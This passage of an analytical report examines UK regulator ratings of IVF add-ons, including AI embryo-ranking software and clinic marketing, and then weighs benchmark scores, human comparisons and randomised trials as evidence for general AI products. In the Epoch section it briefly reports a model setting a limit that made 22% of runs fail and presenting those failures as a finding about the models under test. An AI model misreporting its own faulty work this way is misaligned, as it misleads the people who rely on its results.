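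Clinics that do show a rating may show an outdated one. King's Global Affairs summarises a study by van Blarikom and Perrotta (2026), who compared how clinic websites, newspapers and professional publications in the Netherlands and the UK describe AI in IVF. Most of the UK clinic websites in their sample still showed an older, more favourable rating for time-lapse imaging after the HFEA had downgraded it. Such errors reach many people, since 81% of patients used clinic websites for information in 2024, up from 49% in 2018, while 58% used the HFEA's website.

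The HFEA's audience may also be shrinking. According to its minutes, staff told the board in September 2025 that visits to the website had dipped, partly because of the summer holidays and possibly because people were using AI search tools instead. An AI search tool that draws on clinic pages could repeat an outdated rating to someone who never visits the clinic's site or the HFEA's.

### What patients make of the colours

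Lensen, Armstrong and colleagues (2023), in *'It all depends on why it's red'*, asked patients, doctors and embryologists in the UK and Australia about the old three-colour scheme. Patients noticed that red was ambiguous and that nothing was rated green, and they questioned the value of a traffic-light system with no greens. This is understandable, although a patient can still learn from such a list that she can reasonably do without everything on it.

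The people interviewed also wanted to see the studies behind each rating, results for patients like themselves, and ratings for more options, such as acupuncture. The 2023 reform met some of these requests by adding ratings for particular groups of patients, but it also introduced a distinction between grey and black that patients could easily miss. Interviews about the new colours would show whether patients notice the difference.

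The closest evidence to an experiment comes from Australia, where University of Melbourne researchers built a website called Evidence-based IVF. Progress Educational Trust's *New IVF add-ons information website launches* (2025) describes it as similar in concept to the HFEA's ratings. CenterWatch's *A New Website for Australian IVF Patients* lists a trial of the site with 1,217 participants in March and April 2025. One group read the site's information on receptivity testing, EmbryoGlue or intralipids. The other group read text on the same add-on that the researchers had compiled from the top three Google results, according to BiotechHunter's *A New Website for Australian IVF Patients*.

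Comparing the website with a Google search is sensible, because many patients would otherwise rely on Google. But the trial measures only whether readers grasp the main point and find the information acceptable. It does not compare colours with plain words or track what patients buy at clinics. The website's launch date was two days after the trial's planned end, so the results can hardly have influenced the first version.

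### Whose advice patients believe

Lensen and colleagues interviewed patients and professionals, who mostly trusted the HFEA's website, largely because a government body runs it, although some thought the regulator too cautious. Patients also trust their clinics, which may tell them something different. In the HFEA's 2024 survey, 44% of patients who had used an extra said they chose it because the clinic told them it would increase their chance of having a baby, although no add-on has a green rating for that. Some of these patients may have meant a supplement or another extra that the HFEA doesn't rate, but many clinics probably recommend add-ons more strongly than the evidence supports.

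Patients who look for a second opinion online will often find encouragement to buy. *Dr Reddit?*, a study of 32,420 posts and comments on an IVF forum in late 2024, found 347 recommendations about add-ons, 81% of which favoured using them. Good evidence contradicted or failed to support 69% of the 161 claims that an add-on was beneficial. Of the personal stories, 64% described success and 36% described failure. People whose treatment worked may be keener to tell their story, and many of them would have had a baby without the add-on. The forum is international, so it shows only part of what a UK patient is likely to read.

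Patients may want an add-on even if they accept that it is unproven. *Ethics and IVF add-ons* reports an unpublished online survey of 620 infertile patients, most of whom said they would try add-ons that lacked scientific evidence. Willingness was higher among those already in treatment (97%) than among those yet to start (84%). Respondents did not have to pay for the add-ons, so fewer would probably buy them. But better information about the evidence would have little effect on what patients like these buy.

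### Add-on use before and after the ratings

The HFEA has surveyed patients three times since it first published ratings in 2017. The first came before the traffic lights launched publicly in 2019, and the third came a year after the HFEA announced the five colours.

| Survey | Respondents | What the figure covers | Used at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 1,000 | Add-ons, among patients treated in the past five years | 71% |
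| 2021 | 1,233 | Add-ons at any time, among patients treated in the past ten years | 65% |
| 2024 | 1,500 | Add-ons, other extra tests and treatments, and emerging technologies, in the most recent treatment | 73% |

The three surveys do not establish that use fell after the traffic lights and rose after the five colours. The 2024 question covered a longer list of extras, which would tend to raise the figure, but a shorter period, which would tend to lower it. The polling company YouGov ran the 2018 survey, while the HFEA ran the other two itself. None of the samples was random, and the HFEA did not weight the 2024 answers to match the patient population.

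The 73% may also be too high. The HFEA reports that 407 of the 1,500 respondents had used none of the listed add-ons and that 75 were not sure. Subtracting only the 407 gives 73%, so the figure seems to include the 75 who were unsure. Without them it would be 68%, unless some of them had also ticked a named add-on.

The 2024 survey also does not show clearly what happened after the HFEA introduced its new rating colours in October 2023. It covered treatment as far back as 2019, and many respondents must have finished theirs before then.

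Figures for single add-ons are a little more informative, because they don't depend on the length of the list.

| Add-on | 2018 | 2021 | 2024 | Rating for the chance of a baby in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endometrial scratching | 24% | 14% of private patients, 9% of NHS patients | 10% | Yellow |
| Time-lapse imaging | 19% | 27% | 26% | Black |
| PGT-A | Not given | 7% | 13% | Red |

Scratching, rated yellow, lost more customers than any red or black add-on, which is not what one would expect if the colours strongly influenced patients. Most of the fall had happened by 2021, before the five-colour ratings replaced the traffic lights, so the traffic lights may have contributed to it but the five colours cannot have caused it. Doctors also read trials themselves, and some may have stopped recommending an uncomfortable procedure as a result.

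Use of PGT-A nearly doubled while it was rated red. The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 4 to 8 percentage points, so chance does not explain it. Age explains little of it. Respondents aged 38 or over made up 35% of the sample in 2024, compared with 30% in 2021, which would add only about one point even if older patients used PGT-A 20 points more often than younger ones. But buying PGT-A does not show that a patient ignored the HFEA. Patients aged 40 to 42 used it most (28%), and its rating for older women is grey. Others may have wanted it for its green rating on miscarriage.

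The growth in time-lapse imaging is also hard to interpret. The HFEA noted in 2022 that many clinics had begun to offer it free, which might explain the growth. Patients who get it free waste no money on it, so the number of users is a poor measure of whether ratings protect people from wasting money. Estimates of use also vary with the sample. In a UK survey by Queen Mary University of London, 82 of the 198 people who answered the question (41%) had used time-lapse imaging, compared with the HFEA's figure of 26%.

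Private and NHS patients can read the same ratings, yet private patients are more likely to use add-ons and more likely to have followed their clinic's advice in choosing them (61% against 39%). In 2024 the gap in use between the two groups was 19 percentage points, larger than any change in overall use between surveys. The groups differ in other ways, but who pays for treatment seems to affect the use of add-ons more than the ratings do.

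The 2023 reform would allow a better test, because it split four add-ons previously rated red between three colours. If patients respond to colours, sales of assisted hatching and IMSI, which became grey, should have risen relative to sales of PGT-A, which stayed red. The HFEA could check this by asking clinics for their monthly sales of each from 2022 to 2025. This comparison would be far more informative than three surveys with different questions, although it would not be a randomised trial.

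### How one seller words a black rating

Care Fertility's clinics sell the Caremaps-AI ranking software. In September 2025 the company's sales page, *CareMaps-AI® Embryo Selection*, said that the software "has proven higher birth rates than standard methods". Further down, the page acknowledged that the HFEA had rated time-lapse imaging black, and it advised patients to read the HFEA's information before deciding. It then said that the rating did not cover individual programs such as Caremaps-AI, and that too little evidence had been published on them.

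These statements are inconsistent, because if there is too little published evidence to judge the software, nobody has proven that it leads to more births. The page supports its claim with the company's own studies from 2017 and 2019, the first of which, as described earlier, was not a randomised trial. SCAAC has not assessed Caremaps-AI by name, but the page leaves out SCAAC's separate black rating for automated analysis, including AI. Under the HFEA's definitions, a product with insufficient evidence would be rated grey, which is not a reason to pay for it.

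Care Fertility's help page *What is Caremaps-Ai?*, online in July 2026, says that time-lapse imaging "isn't currently HFEA-rated green" but does not mention its black rating. The statement is accurate, but no add-on is rated green for the outcome of having a baby. A patient could take the wording to mean that the evidence is mixed or that a green rating is coming, when the HFEA's position is that good studies found no effect.

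Care Fertility's *IVF add-ons* (June 2026) correctly explains that the rating is black, meaning that moderate- to high-quality evidence shows no effect on the chance of a baby. The article responds to a new review in a *Lancet* journal, which found that most of the ten most common add-ons had not been shown to improve live birth rates. It then introduces Caremaps-AI as the area "where we've gone further", but gives no trial result showing that this helps.

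The same article lists PICSI with EmbryoGlue and scratching as add-ons for which the review found weak signs of benefit. It gives the HFEA's amber ratings for EmbryoGlue and scratching but omits the black rating for PICSI. It then recommends another sperm-selection device that is not on the HFEA's list. Readers who don't check the HFEA's website would not know that SCAAC had reached a less hopeful conclusion about PICSI.

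Someone who just wants to know what Caremaps-AI is will probably read the help page instead of a 16-minute article, so the article, which gives the clearest explanation, may have the fewest readers. The black rating has not visibly reduced the price either. Care Fertility used to quote £995 for Caremaps-AI and listed it at £1,075 in Manchester in 2026.

Van Blarikom and Perrotta also studied this kind of marketing. According to a summary by King's Global Affairs, one British group charges £995 a cycle for an in-house AI tool, although studies by its own staff show only a marginal gain. The summary does not name the group, which could be Care Fertility. British clinics often present AI as a move away from slow, expensive trials towards data-driven care. Van Blarikom and Perrotta argue that this shifts the burden of proof from independent trials to a clinic's own figures. A clinic that takes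 this view can dismiss a black rating as based on an outdated kind of evidence. But patients who buy an add-on differ from those who don't, which can bias a clinic's figures however much data it collects.

### What the HFEA can enforce

The 2023 ratings did not restrict sales, although the headline of the BBC's *Clampdown on unproven fertility treatment add-ons* suggested that they did. The HFEA does not control prices, and many add-ons fall outside its legal remit, as Progress Educational Trust explains. The HFEA can license and inspect clinics, and it has a duty to inform patients.

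The HFEA's code of practice requires clinics to tell patients what an add-on involves, how likely it is to help and what it costs, and to link to the ratings. The HFEA's survey suggests that compliance is poor. Only 52% of the patients asked about their extras said the clinic had explained how effective these were and what evidence supported them, and 37% said it had explained any risks. Clinics must also give private patients a personalised breakdown of costs, and 62% received one. Inspectors could check add-on pages for outdated ratings in a few minutes per clinic, which would at least enforce the existing rule.

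The profession has, on paper, accepted much stricter limits. In 2019 the HFEA and ten professional and patient groups signed a consensus statement saying that clinics should offer an add-on only if more than one high-quality study had shown it to be safe and effective, and should stop if concerns arose (HFEA, *Fertility regulator calls for clinics to be more open about treatment add-ons*). Nine bodies, including the HFEA, updated the statement in 2023. According to Progress Educational Trust, the new version says that clinics should offer add-ons that lack strong evidence only in research, and should not charge patients extra for taking part.

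If clinics followed the statement, no patient would pay for embryo ranking as a way to improve her chance of a baby. Clinics face no penalty for disregarding it and have a commercial reason to do so. Progress Educational Trust reported in 2019 that clinics felt obliged to offer add-ons because patients would otherwise go elsewhere. A clinic that stops selling an add-on may lose patients to a competitor that still sells it, even if both would be content for neither to sell it. A rule that binds every clinic would remove this disadvantage, but publishing a rating does little to reduce it.

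Consumer law forbids every clinic to mislead patients about an add-on, whether by what it says or by what it leaves out. The Competition and Markets Authority published guidance for fertility clinics in 2021. The Advertising Standards Authority can tell a clinic to withdraw a misleading advertisement, though it cannot impose a fine. Neither body needs an HFEA rating to act, but a black rating is useful evidence against a clinic that promises more births, and this may be the most direct way for a rating to cost a seller money. *Moral justification for the use of 'add-ons' in assisted reproductive technology* (2024), which draws on experts' views, also suggests looking at the standards that apply to sellers of consumer goods.

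### Who checks the software

The HFEA is in an even weaker position with AI products. In a paper for the November 2025 board meeting, HFEA staff wrote that the regulator lacks the expertise to assess the algorithms behind AI tools and does not currently say whether any such tool is safe or effective. It can check whether a clinic has evidence of validation, has assessed the risks, trains its staff and keeps a person in charge of decisions. It can also cite a clinic for using a medical device that the manufacturer has not registered. These checks cover how carefully a clinic introduces software, so a clinic could pass all of them while using a product that does not help any patients.

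The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, puts embryo-assessment software in its lowest risk class. Manufacturers certify their own products in this class, and no independent body examines the evidence. The MHRA is revising its rules for software and may move such tools to a higher class. For now, an add-on rating is the only public judgement by a UK regulator on whether AI embryo ranking works.

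The paper says that AI tools can receive add-on ratings, but the conditions are unclear. SCAAC said in February 2024 that a technology should count as an add-on only if patients have a choice and pay for it directly. The HFEA's published definition does not mention payment. Under SCAAC's version, a clinic could avoid a rating by using the software on every patient and raising the price of IVF, so patients would pay for it without knowing. Under the published definition, hiding the charge would not exempt the software, but the definition still covers only optional extras. Neither version clearly applies to software that patients cannot refuse.

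HFEA staff asked the board to choose between developing a position on AI immediately and responding to problems as they arose. SCAAC was due to discuss AI again in February 2026. In late 2026, the black rating for automated time-lapse analysis was still the only rating that covered AI. Waiting costs little, which matters to a regulator that expects a deficit, but products such as Embryo Predict are already on sale. SCAAC does not need to understand an algorithm to rate it, because a randomised trial shows whether patients do better regardless of how the software works. The HFEA's lack of technical expertise is therefore a poor reason to leave still-picture software unrated.

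### The Dutch alternative

Dutch clinics may not charge for unproven add-ons, so the evidence is judged before the sale, and patients do not have to find a rating, interpret it and turn down their doctor's recommendation. National caps also limit prices in the Netherlands, according to King's Global Affairs. UK clinics set their own prices, and UK patients paid privately for about three-quarters of cycles in 2023.

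Dutch clinics describe AI differently too. Many tell patients about the large Dutch trial in which time-lapse imaging and its selection software did not raise pregnancy rates. Van Blarikom and Perrotta point out that this caution also suits the clinics, because around 2,000 patients a year go abroad in search of better odds, and a clinic that can't sell an add-on has a reason to tell patients it doesn't work. British clinics can sell add-ons, so they have an incentive to promote them.

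Some Dutch clinics are exceptions. A university centre pays for its own research on time-lapse imaging and AI, and clinics in an international fertility network call the Dutch system too rigid, much as British sellers might. The network clinics' example suggests that ownership and funding shape what clinics say more than national culture does. Their complaint may have some merit, since requiring proof could delay a good product as well as block a useless one.

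The UK could not just copy the Dutch rule, which works because insurers pay for most early treatment and can refuse to fund what is unproven. The HFEA has no such power over private clinics. But Parliament could forbid clinics to charge separately for add-ons that SCAAC has rated black or red for the chance of a baby, unless another outcome has a green rating. Clinics could still use time-lapse incubators for their own convenience, but could not charge £1,075 for an improvement in the chance of a baby that good trials have not found. Each rating could then reduce clinics' income, so SCAAC would face more lobbying and perhaps legal challenges, and would have to be more careful with weakly supported black ratings such as the one for DHEA.

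### Should patients be free to buy an unproven extra?

Many people would object that an adult who knows the evidence is entitled to spend her own money on a small chance of success. The ratings grew out of this idea. *The trouble with IVF and randomised control trials* traces them to a BBC investigation for which Oxford researchers reviewed the evidence on add-ons and criticised the HFEA's guidance to patients. The HFEA's 2017 response was meant to inform choice "without completely denying patient-access to potentially beneficial innovations". IVF and ICSI themselves entered clinics without routine testing in trials, so strictly requiring trials might have delayed treatments that now help many people.

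Some patients also want to feel afterwards that they tried everything, and one British clinic in van Blarikom and Perrotta's study suggested that buying an add-on could give people a greater sense of control. Embryo ranking carries little physical risk, so a well-off patient who buys it for peace of mind may not be making a mistake.

This defence is strongest when the patient knows what she is buying, and often she does not. In the 2024 survey, 28% of the patients asked about their extras did not report understanding why the clinic had used them. Most had followed the clinic's recommendation. Van Blarikom and Perrotta argue that hope and fear of regret count for more than evidence in fertility care, so the HFEA is wrong to assume that clear information will lead patients to decide rationally on the evidence. Queen Mary University of London's *New paper urges clinics to take responsibility*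 reports that Perrotta and Hamper concluded from their interviews that clinics are responsible for what they offer and how they present it.

Their argument may underestimate patients, who can hope for a baby and still understand that a product has failed its trials. It works better as an objection to how clinics sell add-ons than to patients' freedom to buy them. A clinic that believes in informed choice could print the black rating and its meaning beside the price, and see how many patients still want the add-on. If sales did not fall, that would be good evidence that patients value something other than a higher chance of a baby.

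Respect for patients' choices does not justify charging them for an experiment without learning from the results. The HFEA forecast about 68,000 IVF cycles for 2025/26. If 26% of them used time-lapse imaging, that would be more than 17,000 cycles a year. The efficient trial design described earlier needs about 1,440 women to rule out a 5-point loss, and the same number to rule out a 5-point gain. Even if only a quarter of these patients were eligible and willing, UK clinics could recruit that many in about four months. Patients would have access to the software without paying extra, as the consensus statement recommends, and later patients would know whether it was worth having.

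## Capability claims for general AI products and the evidence behind them

IVF trials can measure success by the number of babies born, but no single measure works for chatbots, agents and other general AI products, because people use them for so many purposes. Their makers instead publish capability claims, which are statements about what a product can do or what its users will gain. Most of the evidence they offer comes from tests that involved no customers.

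### Benchmark scores, human comparisons and gains for users

A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of test tasks that a model gets right. A human comparison measures the model's work against a person's on the same task. A claim of user gain is that people achieve something with the product that they would not have achieved without it. To be testable, each kind of claim must specify an outcome, a comparator and a population.

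| Claim | Outcome | Comparator | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Share of tasks solved, and who or what decides that | Other models run with the same settings | The test tasks, and the model version and settings |
| Human comparison | Quality, time or cost of the finished work | People with a stated level of skill, tools and time | The kind of work that the tasks represent |
| User gain | Change in what the user gets done | Similar users without the product, or with an older one | The users, and what they use it for |

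A complete claim of user benefit might be that accountants randomly assigned to use an assistant for a month closed their clients' books 10% sooner, and made no more errors, than accountants assigned to work without it.

Embryo-ranking software has all three kinds of evidence: accuracy scores on old records, comparisons with embryologists on pairs of embryos, and randomised trials of patient benefit. Only the trials showed that the software's good scores led to little benefit for patients.

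### What OpenAI claimed for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model that the company launched in September 2026, contains claims of every kind.

| Claim | Kind | Evidence in the announcement | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the world's most intelligent" model | Benchmark | First on many tests, fourth on one general index | A definition of intelligence |
| "the best model for software engineering to date" | Benchmark | First on three of six coding measures | A reason to prefer those three |
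| "effectively reaching human parity" on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar game-like levels | Human | More efficient than a human baseline on 96% of levels | Who the humans were |
| Does many everyday tasks "faster than you can" | Human | 1.9 times as fast as the previous set-up | Any timing of people |
| "higher quality output" for a client's customers | User | A quotation from the client's chief executive | A measure of quality and a comparison group |

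Anthropic's Claude models are ahead of Astra on several of the measures OpenAI published. Astra scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind Claude Fable 5.1 (65.7), Claude Opus 5 (63.1) and Claude Fable 5 (62.1). On the three coding measures where it was not first, it trailed by about a point or less. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra leads Fable 5.1 on this index by 166 to 164 overall but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Astra is clearly among the best coding models, but whether it is the best depends on which tests one counts.

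The evidence for "the world's best computer use model" is missing competitors. The announcement gives results on three computer-use tests, but no score for Fable 5.1 on any of them.

OpenAI explains in its footnotes that each score is the highest at any level of effort, and that the model may behave slightly differently in ChatGPT than in testing. On one coding benchmark, Astra received an extra instruction to write clean code and avoid unnecessary files. These differences may be small, but a customer who uses the default settings is not buying quite what was tested. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the footnotes and the unfavourable scores, which make the headline claims easier to check.

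The evidence that Astra is faster than "you" is weaker, because it compares Astra with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations of computer tasks, Astra took about 40 minutes per task and Sol about 75. The claim depends on how long a person would take, but that figure does not appear.

The announcement relies on quotations from customers as evidence of gains to users. A manager at the trading firm Jane Street, for example, reports that Astra's code "requires less iteration to reach production quality". This would be useful to measure, and the firm could do so by counting the iterations. Several of the other companies quoted sell products built on such models, so they benefit if their own customers think highly of Astra.

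Other companies announce their products in a similar way. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists feats such as formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A feat shows that the model can do something at least once, which is enough for a theorem, but a customer who needs a hundred routine jobs done wants to know how often the model succeeds. Anthropic also credits the models with helping its engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible" software migrations, which is a claim about what would have happened without the models.

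### Benchmarks as surrogate outcomes

A benchmark score is a surrogate outcome for usefulness, as clinical pregnancy is for live birth, but it predicts a product's usefulness in a customer's work much less reliably than clinical pregnancy predicts live birth.

A model may score well on a benchmark because it met the answers, or something close to them, during training. OpenAI raised this concern about ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on the original benchmark and 39% on a new version built from flaws from the previous three months. Some of the new flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules, so the drop may overstate the effect of prior exposure.

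Benchmarks also favour work that is easy to mark. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) adds that developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on benchmarks. In reviews announced that October in *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), Epoch AI judged one benchmark sound and three flawed, and could not find enough information to judge another four.

Scores tend to be lower on private code. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) uses code the company licensed from real businesses, with tasks such as correcting bills and calculating taxes. Fable 5.1 had the highest success rate, 38.8%, compared with 67.4% on DeepSWE, one of the coding benchmarks in the Astra announcement. The private tasks may simply be harder, and there are only ten, so a different set could change the figure a lot.

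The choice of tasks can change which product comes first. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields where they expect the most advanced models to be most valuable, such as chip design and finance. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although they call it bad at software engineering. A law firm and a software company could reasonably draw different conclusions from the same ranking.

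Benchmarks can still show large changes in capability. A model that solves nearly all of a hard mathematics test is better at mathematics than one that solves 5% of it, and models have also improved on tests of real work over the same period. But benchmarks are a poor guide to small differences between leading products, or to how much a particular customer will gain.

### Testing a model on an organisation's own work

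Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* suggests testing AI on tasks that people regularly do at work. When the researcher Anson Ho tried this with his own job in February 2026, AI failed every task. Epoch AI then collected tasks from across the organisation, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research, and graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff.

In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks. The leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements. Hong and colleagues explain that the models tended to meet the easier requirements, so this score does not mean AI could do 65% of the work. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models under test. Fable 5.1 put too much information in a chart, although it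 had seen many examples of the house style. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a further round in November. Again, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 about 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and had difficulty identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason not to let a product grade itself.

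The tests are limited to one small organisation, whose own staff set the standard. Epoch also removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Removing tasks that AI already does well keeps the test difficult but lowers the average score, so the score doesn't measure the share of Epoch's work that AI can do.

To meet the standard, work must be good enough to use without a person's help. A draft that needs ten minutes of correction fails, even if it saves its user three hours. No model met the standard, but the models could still produce large gains for Epoch's staff, which the tests did not measure.

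### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index compares AI with paid freelancers on 240 projects that clients had commissioned through online platforms. Each project includes the original brief and the freelancer's finished work, and graders decide whether the AI's version is at least as good. Because the index specifies the outcome, the comparator and the kind of work, it supports a much more precise claim than "human parity".

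When the benchmark appeared in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects and earned $1,720, according to Scale AI, one of the organisations behind it. Of the failed submissions, 45.6% were below the standard a client would accept, and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, with missing files or videos that stopped early. By November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, the 95% confidence interval for 41.3% is about ±6 points, so chance cannot explain the rise or Fable 5.2's lead.

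A client's gain from a 41.3% success rate depends on the cost of checking the results. In a hypothetical example, a freelancer charges $500 for a project, while an AI attempt costs $70, including the client's time to check it. If the attempt fails, the client hires the freelancer.

| Success rate | Average cost of trying AI first | Compared with hiring the freelancer |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $558 | $58 more |
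| 14% | $500 | The same |
| 41.3% | $364 | $136 less |

On these figures, trying AI first went from losing money to saving 27% in about a year. But if harder checking raised the total cost of an attempt to $250, trying AI first would still lose money at 41.3%. The index does not measure the cost of checking, and faults that clients overlook will cost them money later.

### A trial of experienced programmers

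To measure what users gain, researchers have to compare people who have the product with people who don't. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) did this for the research group METR between February and June 2025, in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 open-source developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each. When it was, most developers used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

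| | Change in time when developers could use AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast beforehand | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

The 95% confidence interval for the measured effect runs from 2% to 39% more time, so it excludes any time saving, including the one the developers forecast. The developers were experts working on large projects they knew well, which probably left less room for AI to help than there would be with a beginner or a new project. The trial therefore doesn't show that the tools slow programmers in general.

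The study's finding about testimony applies more widely. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers thought they had needed 80 minutes with it, but based on the measurements, they needed 119. They had done the work themselves and had no product to sell, yet they got the direction of the effect wrong. They could not see how long the same task would have taken without AI, just as IVF patients cannot see what would have happened without an add-on. Customer quotations in product announcements are the same kind of evidence, usually from people with more reason to be favourable.

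The design has an advantage over IVF trials because one person can work both with and without the product many times. Sixteen people were enough to detect a 19% slowdown, and the researchers knew the outcome of a task as soon as somebody finished it. However, they could not blind the developers, because anyone can tell whether they are using AI.

### When people refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a programming task with less guidance. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more).

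Pooling the two groups gives a time saving of about 6%, with an interval from roughly 16% less time to 5% more, so the trial is consistent with either a useful gain or no gain. The original developers went from a 19% slowdown to an 18% time saving. Chance would not easily explain a change that large, although only 10 of the 16 took part again.

METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because of which developers took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided issues that AI could finish "in just 2 hours, but I have to spend 20 hours".

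A trial can miss a large saving if developers choose which tasks to include. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 2 hours with or without AI, and one that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the researchers will measure no saving.

METR concludes that the true saving is probably larger than its estimate. It is probably right about the direction of the bias, because the missing people and tasks are those for which developers expected AI to help most. But the size of the bias is unknown, because developers' expectations were badly wrong in the first trial. The first trial had this bias too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

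METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may also have discouraged people from taking part. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others found it hard to say how long a task took, because they worked on something else while the AI was running.

METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, preset tasks, and assigning each developer to work either with or without AI for the whole experiment. Another option would be to compare a new product with the one people already use. Fewer people would refuse to take part because nobody would have to give up AI, and most buyers now want to know whether the new version is worth paying for. Comparing a product with no AI at all is easiest when the product is new and its users don't yet depend on it, as is also the case with IVF add-ons.

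### Chatbots and medical decisions

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues compared three things that companies might report about a medical chatbot: its exam score, its answers when it works alone, and the decisions of people who use it. (LLMs, or large language models, are the systems behind chatbots.) The study had 1,298 participants in the UK.

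Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any other method they would normally use at home. The control group mostly searched the internet or relied on their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

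| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right action when working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People who used the models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If about a third of model users succeeded, that odds ratio implies that about 47% of the control group did.

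Performance fell in two stages. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition less often in conversation than when they were given the whole scenario, partly because people left things out. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. Second, participants often failed to adopt a correct suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, but only 34% were right, and people were hardly better than chance at identifying the correct ones.

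The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Chatbot users were not clearly better or worse than the control group at choosing what action to take, which matters more than naming the illness. All groups chose correctly about 43% of the time. With 600 responses in each group, the 95% interval for the difference between two groups is about 6 points either side, so a modest benefit or harm is still possible.

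The models' scores on exam questions did not predict how well people did when using them. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, covering the same medical conditions as the scenarios. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while people using it were right less than 20% of the time. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with simulated patients, played by another language model. The simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results correlated only weakly with the real ones. A company therefore cannot rely on exam questions or simulated patients to show that its chatbot helps patients.

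The participants were only imagining an illness. Real patients know their own symptoms and have more reason to describe them fully, but they may also be frightened or confused. Newer models may also ask better questions. OpenAI's announcement reports scores of 63.4% for Astra and 60.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark. These scores don't show whether members of the public make better decisions with Astra, but a repeat of this trial could settle that.

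### More favourable trials

Other randomised trials have found large gains, mostly on short, well-defined tasks. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes a trial in which programmers had to build a simple web server as quickly as they could. Those who had GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code, finished 55.8% faster. In *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave professionals short writing tasks from their own occupations. Access to ChatGPT cut the time they took by 40% and raised the graded quality of their work by 18%.

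These results do not contradict METR's first trial. A programmer who starts from an empty file can use almost any code that works, whereas an expert on a mature project has to make new code fit thousands of existing lines. The claim that an assistant "makes programmers faster" would have been true for the web server task but false for METR's experts, so sellers need to state which users and tasks it covers.

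Companies could test office products in the same way. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) is about an AI agent for IT administrators and cites earlier randomised trials of security assistants.

### Which version a trial tested

Trials of AI products go out of date much faster than trials of a drug.

| Trial | Product tested | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
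| *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* | GitHub Copilot with OpenAI's Codex model | One set task finished 55.8% faster |
| Becker and colleagues | Mostly Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet | Tasks took 19% longer |
| METR, second trial | AI tools of late 2025, versions not named | No clear change in time |
| Bean and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ | Fewer relevant conditions named, no clear change in choice of action |

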